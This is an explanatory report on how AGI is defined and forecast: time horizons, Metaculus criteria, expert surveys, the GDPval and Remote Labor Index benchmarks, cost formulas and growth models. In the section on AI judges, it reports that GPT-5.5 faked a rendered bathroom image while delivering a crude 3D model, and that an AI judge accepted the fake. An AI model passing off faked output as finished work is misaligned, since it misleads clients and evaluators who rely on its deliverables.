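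A one-month horizon is the easier threshold to defend, because work of that length usually involves planning, finding mistakes and changing course, and METR's definition of AGI includes projects that last for months. But METR counts only connected work that people can't easily divide, so solving 1,000 one-hour problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A system with a horizon of a few hours might therefore take over much of the job of an accountant who spends a month on separate invoices. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a system with a one-month horizon in software might have a horizon of only minutes in other work.

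It is also unclear how often people would succeed at month-long tasks. METR calculates a task's length from successful human attempts, so a month-long task is one that takes people a month when they succeed. A system with a 50 percent success rate would equal skilled people if half of them would fail, but it would be much worse than them if nearly all would succeed.

A year has the same problems and is far harder to test. Timing three people on each of ten month-long tasks would take two and a half years of paid work, which is expensive but possible. The same test with year-long tasks would take 30 years of paid work, and even if everyone worked at once, the results would arrive a year later, when horizons might be ten times as long. Few people do a 2,000-hour task alone, since employers usually divide such projects among a team. METR would have to rely on experts' guesses about how long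 the work should take, so the line would no longer be based on measured human times.

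## How do forecasters turn AGI into a question that can be settled?

Before anyone can mark a prediction of AGI by 2035 as right or wrong, the question needs a *resolution rule*, which states what has to happen, and a judge, who decides whether it has happened. Choosing a time horizon of one month, for example, would supply only part of the resolution rule. The question also needs a rule for dating the event, because a company may build a system long before anyone outside hears of it. Forecasters have filled in these details in very different ways, and their median dates run from the late 2020s to the end of the century.

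### Two lists of tests on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which it combines into a community median. It has two well-known questions about AGI. In January 2020 the user Anthony posted the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. An earlier version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called the same target AGI outright. A single system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do:

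- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to it, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to (in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy);
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
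- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", able, for example, to explain its answer to an SAT problem. This stops a developer from bundling four specialised programs together. A public demonstration settles the question, and so does a credible statement by the developer that an existing system could pass. If people disagree, the author and two AI experts of his choice vote. The answer is the date when someone first described the system and its abilities in public, even if the vote comes later.

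Current models can almost certainly reach the Winograd and SAT scores, but nobody outside the companies can check the limit on SAT exams in the training data, because developers don't publish that data. They train models on much of the internet, where old exams are easy to find. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019 and nobody ever won the silver prize, so the judges would have to decide what counts as an equivalent test. The Atari game is still a usable test. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make success plausible, but developers have little to gain from demonstrating it on a 1984 game.

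The harder question asks about the "first general AI system" and requires only that some humans can pass each test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on another forecasting site, uses the same criteria. The system must

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose it;
- control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people;
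- answer at least 75 percent of questions correctly in every subject, and 90 percent on average, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects;
- solve 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer.

AI systems seem to have passed the written tests, or nearly so. Several models had exceeded 86 percent on MMLU by 2024, according to Sarma and colleagues. But MMLU and APPS are old and public, so training on the test questions may now account for part of a high score. The Turing test is still meaningful, though someone has to organise it and set up a system to pass as human, which companies usually train their assistants not to do. Assembling the model car is the clearest remaining obstacle, since no robot seems to have done it in public.

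Metaculus's median forecast for the easier question moved 16 months later in less than a year, while AI was improving quickly. In August 2025 the median was April 2027, with a 25 percent chance of a date before 9 January 2026. The median was October 2027 by the end of October, and 23 August 2028 on 26 July 2026. The median for the harder question moved earlier over a similar period. It was June 2033 in October 2025, September 2032 in March 2026, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in July 2026.

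The easier question's date more likely moved later because forecasters increasingly doubt that anyone will run its outdated tests than because they have become more pessimistic about the technology. Pessimism should probably have moved the harder question's date later too. Sarma and colleagues expect verifiable criteria to produce earlier dates than surveys, because narrow criteria are easier to meet. That is reasonable for tests that developers want to pass, but narrow criteria can also delay the date if nobody tries to meet them.

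### Every task or every job?

Surveys avoid the problem of outdated tests by describing the goal in general terms. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, and its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports two questions about machines outperforming people.

*High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists when machines, without human help, can do every task better and at a lower cost than human workers. *Full automation of labour* exists when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the whole job better and at a lower cost than human workers. In both cases, respondents were to ignore advantages that come from being human, such as being eligible for a jury, and to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

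The dates below are the years in which the combined forecast reaches 50 percent. The dates for the 2024 survey come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

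These gaps are strange. If machines can do every task in a surgeon's job better and more cheaply than a surgeon, they can do the job, so the two dates should be close together. In every survey, they are more than half a century apart.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. They point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other question came after respondents had been asked about particular occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and had named one that would be among the last to be automated. Those earlier questions could plausibly explain much of the gap, because someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will naturally base their date for "every occupation" on that job, while someone asked about "every task" may think of typical tasks. But nobody seems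 to have tested this by changing the order of the questions.

Sarma and colleagues offer a neater explanation, that full automation requires deployment as well as capability. This contradicts the survey's instruction to think about feasibility, although some respondents may have ignored it. Their review also uses an older survey's definition of HLMI, the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical human. A machine could meet that standard while being worse than people at many tasks, so the 2047 date doesn't apply to that definition.

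The form of the question also affects the answers. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought an event would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within a set number of years. The first group's answers gave HLMI a 50 percent chance within 17 years, while the second group's gave it the same chance within 34 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports a similar pattern for full automation. The median respondent in the first group gave it a 50 percent chance within 70 years, while the median respondent in the second gave it only a 10 percent chance within 50 years.

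Adamczewski prefers to treat the two questions as one and pool the answers, which gives a median of 2073 for the 2023 survey. If both questions describe the same event, this is better than quoting only 2047, as most people have done. But if respondents understood them differently, 2073 is not a forecast for either one. He also recommends against giving a single year, because the experts disagree so much. A quarter of them put the probability of automation by 2048 below 1 percent, and another quarter put it above 60 percent.

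The newest HLMI date, 2042, comes from answers that AI Impacts collected in December 2024 but didn't publish until September 2026. At the time of the survey, o1 was one of the best available models and had a time horizon of about 40 minutes. The 1,580 respondents had published at leading AI venues in 2023, and only about 10 percent of the researchers invited had replied. According to Portfolio, the survey's authors think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less at those venues than they used to.

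A looser definition produces much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Twenty-two percent of respondents said AGI already existed, and another 44 percent expected it within five years. The sample is too small to provide strong evidence, and the poll differs from the AI Impacts survey in its respondents and date as well as its definition.

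### A majority vote

Neither the AI Impacts survey nor the October poll has a judge to decide whether its questions have been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), uses the panel itself as the judge. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it did.

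AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The professionals' performance is fixed at its 2025 level, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better tools. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote gives a different definition, which requires beating the top human performance on most non-physical work tasks. A system that was better than nine lawyers in ten could meet the first standard and fail the second.)

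The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of such an agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047 under the same assumption.

"Experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore overstates the result. A forecaster who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent. That chance would reach 50 percent only in the late 2050s, when the conditional probability reached 62.5 percent.

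A vote lets future judges use evidence that nobody could foresee in 2026, so the question shouldn't become outdated like the Atari test. But panelists have to predict one another's opinions, and the panel's membership will probably change long before 2050. The vote also records when experts agree that a system is AGI, which may be years after the system first exists.

Requiring the system to be commercially available could delay the date further. Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. A company could use such a system for years without the system meeting the panel's definition.

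### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks several milestones, including one that could happen entirely inside a company. This milestone, the *automated coder*, is a system that could replace the whole coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. It would qualify even if it couldn't practise law or assemble a model car.

The group cares about coding because it is part of AI research. If machines write the code, researchers can build the next system faster, and that system may take over more of the research. This could lead to an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating rate. The group also forecasts a much broader milestone, AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

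*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references the group's November update, whose title includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The automated coder comes before the intelligence explosion in this sequence, so the title implies that the coder would arrive by 2027, although it doesn't give a median forecast.

Coding is also a sensible milestone because researchers agree more about the path up to it than about what follows. The people Field interviewed broadly expected AI to progress from assistants to "autonomous AI developers", but disagreed about what would happen next. The weakness of this milestone is that a company would know first whether it still needed its programmers, and outsiders would largely have to take its word for it.

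| Target | Definition | Judge | Respondents | Median | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Four tests, including the SAT and an Atari game | The author and two experts, if people disagree | About 1,800 Metaculus users | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| First general AI system | Four harder tests, including building a model car | Metaculus | About 1,900 Metaculus users | October 2032 | July 2026 |
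| HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply | None | From a sample of 1,580 AI researchers | 2042 | December 2024 |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | None | From the same sample | 2098 | December 2024 |
| AGI by majority vote | Beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of non-physical tasks | More than half of the panel | AI experts | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
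| Automated coder | All coding at a company building AGI | None named | The AI Futures Project | No median; 2027 or earlier implied | November 2026 |

### Different targets or different speeds?

The same forecaster can give different dates depending on which event is chosen to mark AGI. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be capable of 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He also gives a 50 percent chance that AI will actually do half of those jobs within ten years of that point. If one person quoted his first date and another quoted a date in the 2040s, they could seem to disagree about AI progress while repeating the same forecaster's views.

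Isolating disagreement about pace requires asking different forecasters about the same target. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. All three groups were predicting the same measurement, so the nine-year range can't come from different definitions of AGI.

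The experts also expected the longest 80 percent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. This is good evidence that the experts underestimated the speed of progress on software tasks, though not necessarily in other work.

Comparing the panel with the AI Impacts survey also suggests that definitions don't fully explain the differences between forecasts. The panel's AGI is in most respects easier to reach than HLMI, since it leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and can cost more than a person. Yet the panel's median forecast is eight years later, even though the panelists had seen another 16 months of progress. The delay before a vote may account for some of this gap, but different respondents and question formats probably matter too.

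Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement that definitions can't explain to differing views on whether developers can reach AGI by scaling up current methods and on how much AI will speed up its own development. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. Even a perfectly worded question would therefore leave a wide range of dates.

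For planning, Sarma and colleagues recommend watching for narrower events that would justify a change of course. Two of their examples are AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. An outside tester could check the first with a suitable set of projects. Checking the second would require a rule for what counts as half of research and access to the companies' internal records.

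## Can AI systems do work that people are paid for?

Researchers have tested AI on many kinds of paid work, such as preparing a price quote or animating an advertisement, using samples of real jobs instead of exam questions. The two best-known tests give very different results. On GDPval, which OpenAI built, the leading model in February 2026 matched or beat experienced professionals on 74 percent of tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists mostly of freelance projects, the best published result is 15.8 percent.

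### GDPval: desk work in 44 occupations

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. In each sector they chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. They had an AI model classify every task that the O*NET database lists for an occupation, and counted the occupation as mainly digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, giving more weight to important and frequent ones. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

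Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product that a professional made. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company must send a prospective client a quote, using a spreadsheet of prices and the relevant international standards. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

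Another professional from the same occupation scores a model by reading the request and ranking the unlabelled products, one of which a person made. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The comparisons are not perfectly blind, since Grok's products occasionally referred to Grok by name. A model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the grader prefers its product to the person's, and its *win-or-tie rate* also includes those in which the grader considers them equally good.

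An AI system that does a task as well as people would have a win-or-tie rate above 50 percent, because ties count for both sides. If two equally good accountants competed and a fifth of the comparisons were ties, each would win 40 percent and have a win-or-tie rate of 60 percent.

In the first GDPval results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6 percent. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the top score as of February 2026 as 74 percent, for GPT-5.2 Pro (60 percent wins and 14 percent ties). The best models of late 2026 would probably do better. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with a score of 1890 on a separate version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. But that version uses an AI judge to compare models with one another, so its scores don't convert into win rates against people.

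Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and they most often judged its product acceptable but weaker than the human one. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3 percent that were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. In 23 percent, the new grader thought GPT-5's product was better, which isn't surprising, because graders agree with each other only 71 percent of the time.

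### The Remote Labor Index: freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses existing work, most of it from freelancers. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from people on the platform Upwork for an average of $41 each. Each sample had to include the brief, any input files and the finished product. The final set has 240 projects, such as drawing a floor plan from site photographs or arranging "Singin' in the Rain" for a particular group of instruments.

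| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer's time | 28.9 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Price of the project | $632.60 | $200 |

Three evaluators compare the AI system's product with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The AI system's product passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and "would be accepted by a reasonable client as the commissioned work". The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects in which the AI system's product passes.

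Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because almost everything failed. Two evaluators who each rejected 97.5 percent of products at random would agree about 95 percent of the time. The low scores are believable because many of the failures were obvious. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and others drew houses that changed appearance from one view to the next. Nearly 18 percent of the products had corrupted files.

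| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last three scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which appeared less than eight months after the first results. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists no model newer than Fable 5, so it has no score for GPT-6 Astra. The 15.8 percent figure may therefore be well below what AI could do by the end of 2026.

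The test conditions improved along with the models. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newest ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a larger budget. A second AI agent criticised each draft, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. Some of the rise in scores must come from these changes. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent even after the testers had extended the time limit and added software, so better models probably account for much of the later rise.

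### Why the two tests disagree

Testing different models at different times doesn't fully explain the gap, since the same model, GPT-5, had a win rate of 39 percent on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7 percent on the RLI.

The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and usually produce text or office documents. RLI projects mostly involve images, video, sound or 3D models, partly because evaluators had to judge the results in a web browser. For that reason, Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end programming, although AI is good at programming. RLI projects are therefore harder for AI than remote work as a whole, and GDPval tasks are easier.

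An RLI project is also more likely to have several parts that must fit together. A client who orders a floor plan, furniture layouts and pictures of a new bathroom will probably reject all of them if the pictures don't match the plan. The length of the work doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because the Center for AI Safety found that success on the RLI didn't fall as human hours rose. It therefore decided against calculating a time horizon. AI can finish some projects in minutes that take a person many hours, such as digital art. Transcribing a piece of music is still too hard for AI, though a skilled person can do it quickly. On GDPval, by contrast, models do best on tasks of under two hours.

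GDPval and RLI also apply different standards. An AI's report can win on GDPval because the human report was worse, even if a client would have sent both back, whereas an RLI product has to be good enough for a client to accept. This difference is easy to exaggerate, because an RLI product also has to match the freelancer's, and GDPval counts acceptable but slightly weaker work as a loss. The difference in standards can't by itself explain why the score is 39 percent on GDPval and 1.7 percent on RLI.

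AI models are also at a disadvantage on the RLI because of the tools available to them. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux computers that the testers provide, so models have to use free substitutes. By contrast, a model can make a spreadsheet for GDPval just by writing code.

Both tests make the work easier than it would be in an office, because the system gets all the information it needs at the start. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval requests to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. But both tests make the work harder in one way, because the client can't comment on a draft. A freelancer who made a logo in the wrong shade of blue would fix it after the client pointed it out, whereas an AI system might fail the test for the same mistake. The AI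 critic replaces only part of the client's feedback, because it has no information about what the client wants beyond the brief.

Even a perfect score on either test wouldn't show that AI could replace the people who do this work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on communication or unwritten knowledge. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that professionals spend less time producing work themselves and more time assigning it to AI and checking the results.

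### Longer office tasks

Several newer tests simulate a messier workplace. APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, mixes the files needed for a task with duplicates and files from unrelated projects. The top score was 30 percent in February 2026. *APEX Benchmarks*, from Mercor, a company that sells data to AI developers, now lists 75.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Mercor has revised the test since February, so the scores may not be comparable.

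*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests AI systems on routine business processes of the kind that companies automate with software from Zapier, where Shepard and Salimans work. A single task might involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a chat program. The system has to work out how to use each one, follow company policy and ignore misleading records. A program then checks whether the right data ended up in the right places. According to *AssetForge* (2026), the official score is the percentage of 600 public tasks that a system completes in full on its first try.

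In April, the best models scored below 10 percent on AutomationBench. In September, eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*, a reposted announcement, reported 41.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 28.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the same two models on its own version of the benchmark and reported 69 and 60 percent. The two scores for Astra differ by about 28 points, almost as much as the apparent progress since April, so it makes sense to compare models only within one version.

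Requiring a task to be completely correct can greatly lower a system's score. Suppose a system fills in 20 fields and has a 95 percent chance of getting each one right. With partial credit it would score 95 percent, but if mistakes are independent it would get all 20 right only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). Partial credit is better for tracking progress, while full completion is more relevant when one wrong field sends a payment to the wrong account.

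*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has more than 1,000 tasks in 55 professional fields. More than 250 experts helped design the tasks. Graders can give partial credit between 0 and 1, but only a score of 1 counts as a full pass, as *AgentTime* (2026) explains. On the hardest tasks, the systems tested by June 2026 had an average full-pass rate below 1 percent. The best systems may have done better than this average, which predates Astra.

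*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests how well AI systems operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Its 108 jobs take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and the testers report both full and partial completion, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Unlike GDPval and the RLI, it lets the system ask for missing information or permission in some tasks, and another AI model answers as the user, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026).

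Another approach is to test models on one employer's actual work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they would use for a colleague. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent of the available marks. A system could reach that average without finishing any of the tasks, by earning about two-thirds of the marks on each.

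Together, these tests still cover a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with the O*NET database and finds that only 208 of 923 occupations have even one task with at least five test questions. For healthcare practitioners, the figure is 12 of 89 occupations.

### The cost of one accepted job

None of these scores shows whether using AI would save money. An employer also has to pay someone to check the work and to redo whatever fails. If the employer tries the AI system once and gives any failure to a person, the expected cost of an accepted job is

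cost = m + c + (1 − w) × h

- m is the price of one attempt by the model.
- c is the cost of checking it.
- w is the chance that the attempt is good enough.
- h is the cost of having a person do the job.

Patwardhan and colleagues use this formula for GDPval. On average, an expert's work on a task costs $361, and checking a model's attempt takes 109 minutes and costs $86. They treat w as the win rate, so the expert redoes every attempt that isn't better than human work. An attempt by GPT-5 costs about $0.76, which is 474 times cheaper than the expert. But with checking and redoing included, the cost is 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361 = $307, which is only 1.18 times cheaper than the expert.

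Trying the system first saves money only if m + c is less than w × h. On GDPval, that requires a success rate above roughly 24 percent. GPT-4o's attempts were almost free, but it succeeded only 12.5 percent of the time, so using it would have cost more than not using AI.

| | Attempt | Checking | Chance of success | Redoing failures | Total | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on GDPval | $0.07 | $86 | 12.5% | $316 | $402 | $361 |
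| GPT-5 on GDPval | $0.76 | $86 | 39% | $220 | $307 | $361 |
| Hypothetical model, easy checking | $5 | $86 | 74% | $94 | $185 | $361 |
| Hypothetical model, hard checking | $5 | $270 | 74% | $94 | $369 | $361 |
| Fable 5 on the RLI, at its spending limit | $150 | $4 | 15.8% | $533 | $687 | $633 |

Both hypothetical models succeed as often as GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied. When checking costs $86, the employer saves almost half. When it costs $270, or nearly six hours of an expert's time, the model costs more than the worker even though it does most jobs well enough. Checking a set of accounts could take that long if someone has to trace every figure back to a receipt. This comparison assumes that the employer would trust the worker's accounts without the same check. If the worker's accounts needed it too, the model would be much cheaper.

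The GPT-5 result depends heavily on which failures the expert redoes. If the expert redid only the 29 percent of losses that graders called bad or catastrophic, the cost would fall from $307 to about $151. But the formula leaves out mistakes that the checker misses. About 3 percent of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, which is 1.8 percent of all jobs. If a checker missed one in ten of these catastrophic failures and each cost $50,000, the average job would cost another $92, more than the $54 saving. People make expensive mistakes too, so a fair comparison would need their error rate.

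Another option is to keep asking the model until it succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance of success, this takes 1/w attempts on average and costs (m + c) / w, or $222 for GPT-5. This formula probably underestimates the cost for jobs the model can't do, since it would fail each time. Patwardhan and colleagues think it otherwise overestimates the cost, because a professional can improve the instructions after each failure and gets faster at checking.

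Employers might save money by having another AI model check the work, but an AI judge can accept many products that people would reject. When the Center for AI Safety tried this on the RLI, its AI judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's products, while human evaluators accepted only 6.25 percent. At least 65 percent of the products the judge accepted were therefore not good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, which AI judges still do badly.

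For Fable 5, the table uses the RLI's spending limit of $150 per project as the cost of an attempt and values an evaluator's 11-minute check at the freelancers' average rate. Most attempts cost less than the limit, but the Center for AI Safety doesn't report the average. If Fable 5 is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects, trying it first saves money only when the attempt and the check together cost less than about $100. That threshold may be lower in practice, because the six projects that Manus completed in 2025 were worth $287 on average, less than half the mean price.

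Mazeika and colleagues also report how much AI reduces the cost of the whole set of projects, by taking the cheapest acceptable product for each one. This leaves out the cost of failed attempts and checking, so it is the saving for a buyer who already knows which projects AI can do. Using Fable 5, such a buyer would pay at most $154 for each of its 38 successes, compared with up to about $975 for a buyer who gave it every project and kept only the good results.

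## What would replacing human labour do to output, wages and the labour share?

Tests of individual jobs can't show what would happen if AI took over most of the work in an economy, because millions of people would be looking for other work at the same time and firms would be building more machines. Economists study this with models. In most models of AGI, output grows much faster than it does today and the *labour share*, the fraction of national income paid to workers, falls a long way. Predictions about wages differ, mainly because economists make different assumptions about what other resources production needs and how fast they can grow.

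### Defining AI by its effects

Some definitions of advanced AI refer directly to such effects. *Transformative AI* is AI that causes a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* traces this definition to two 2016 blog posts by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. A system could be transformative without being AGI. For example, one of the original criteria, quoted in LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, concerns AI that could replace human scientists in developing a new technology, and such a system might be unable to run an office. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean in practice.

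In February 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Satya Nadella* that companies announcing their own AGI milestones were doing "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%". Earlier in the interview he also mentioned 7 percent, and 5 percent after inflation for the developed world. An economy doubles in about 7 years at 10 percent growth, 14 years at 5 percent and 35 years at 2 percent.

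A growth test uses figures that governments already publish, so nobody has to choose tasks, a human baseline or a harness. But the result comes late, because AI can't raise growth until firms have adopted it, and Nadella expects that to be hard because companies must change how they work. Growth also depends on policy. If governments banned AI from medicine and law, growth would be lower even though the AI was just as capable. Growth can have other causes too. China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year for three decades from 1980 without advanced AI.

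### Machines that can do any job

A common model of the economy is the Cobb-Douglas production function. With human labour H and capital K (such as buildings and equipment), output is K^(1/3) × H^(2/3). If firms compete for workers, the exponent 2/3 is also the labour share. Now suppose that machines can do anything people can, so that a unit of machine labour M is a perfect substitute for a unit of human labour:

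Y = K^(1/3) × (H + M)^(2/3)

If machines do nine times as much work as people (M = 9H) and capital stays fixed, total labour is ten times as large and output rises by a factor of 10^(2/3), or 4.6. A worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is (2/3) × Y / (H + M). Output rises 4.6-fold and labour tenfold, so the wage falls to 46 percent of its old level. The human share of income is (2/3) × H / (H + M), which falls from 67 percent to 6.7 percent. The owners of the machines receive 60 percent, and the owners of other capital still receive a third.

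Capital wouldn't stay fixed for long, because each unit would earn 4.6 times as much as before and investors would want to build more.

| | Before AI | M = 9H, same capital | M = 9H, 10 times the capital | M = 9H, 20 times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 4.6 | 10 | 12.6 |
| Wage (before = 100) | 100 | 46 | 100 | 126 |
| Return on a unit of capital (before = 100) | 100 | 464 | 100 | 63 |
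| Human share of income | 67% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

With ten times the capital, the economy is like ten copies of the old one, with machines doing nine-tenths of the work. Wages return to their old level, but the human share of income stays at 6.7 percent because it doesn't depend on the amount of capital.

Whether replacing human labour would pass Nadella's test depends on how quickly it happened. A 4.6-fold rise in output would mean average annual growth of 10.8 percent if it took 15 years, but only 5.2 percent if it took 30.

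### Taking AGI literally

In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Tom Cunningham uses this kind of model to argue that AGI would have effects unprecedented in human history. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can, including physical tasks through a robot. He imagines 100 million AGIs in the United States, each equivalent to one worker, with their number doubling every year. Once they greatly outnumber people, the effective labour force also roughly doubles every year.

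Cunningham writes that GDP would then rise by a third each year, before counting any growth in capital. This mistake understates his case, because doubling labour multiplies output by 2^(2/3), an increase of about 59 percent. He adds that capital would grow too, so GDP would "pretty soon" be roughly doubling every year. That is right in the long run but could take about a decade. Suppose capital starts at three times annual output, 5 percent of it wears out each year, and society invests a quarter of its output. If labour doubles every year, output grows by about 60 percent in the first year, 75 percent in the fifth and 95 percent in the tenth. By then the wage has fallen to about 30 percent of its starting level, because the number of machine workers has grown much faster than the stock of buildings and equipment they use.

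One objection is that firms adopt technology slowly, but growth would still exceed ordinary rates if the number of machine workers kept doubling. Cunningham argues that even if actual output took 20 years to close half of its gap with potential output, it would more than double within five years, because potential output would have grown 32-fold. With the slower capital growth above, output would rise by only about 60 percent in five years, or nearly 10 percent a year. A stronger objection is that the number of machine workers might not keep doubling.

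Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute were far more cautious. According to Cunningham, they expected only about 1.5 percent of extra growth from a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The difference between "most" tasks and "every" task could explain part of the disagreement.

### When people still have to do some of the work

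Suppose a new kitchen takes 20 hours of design and 20 hours of fitting. Ten people who each work 40 hours a week can complete ten kitchens a week. If AI takes over the design at almost no cost, all ten people can do the fitting and complete 20 kitchens a week. Output can't more than double, however good the AI becomes at design, because fitting is a *bottleneck*.

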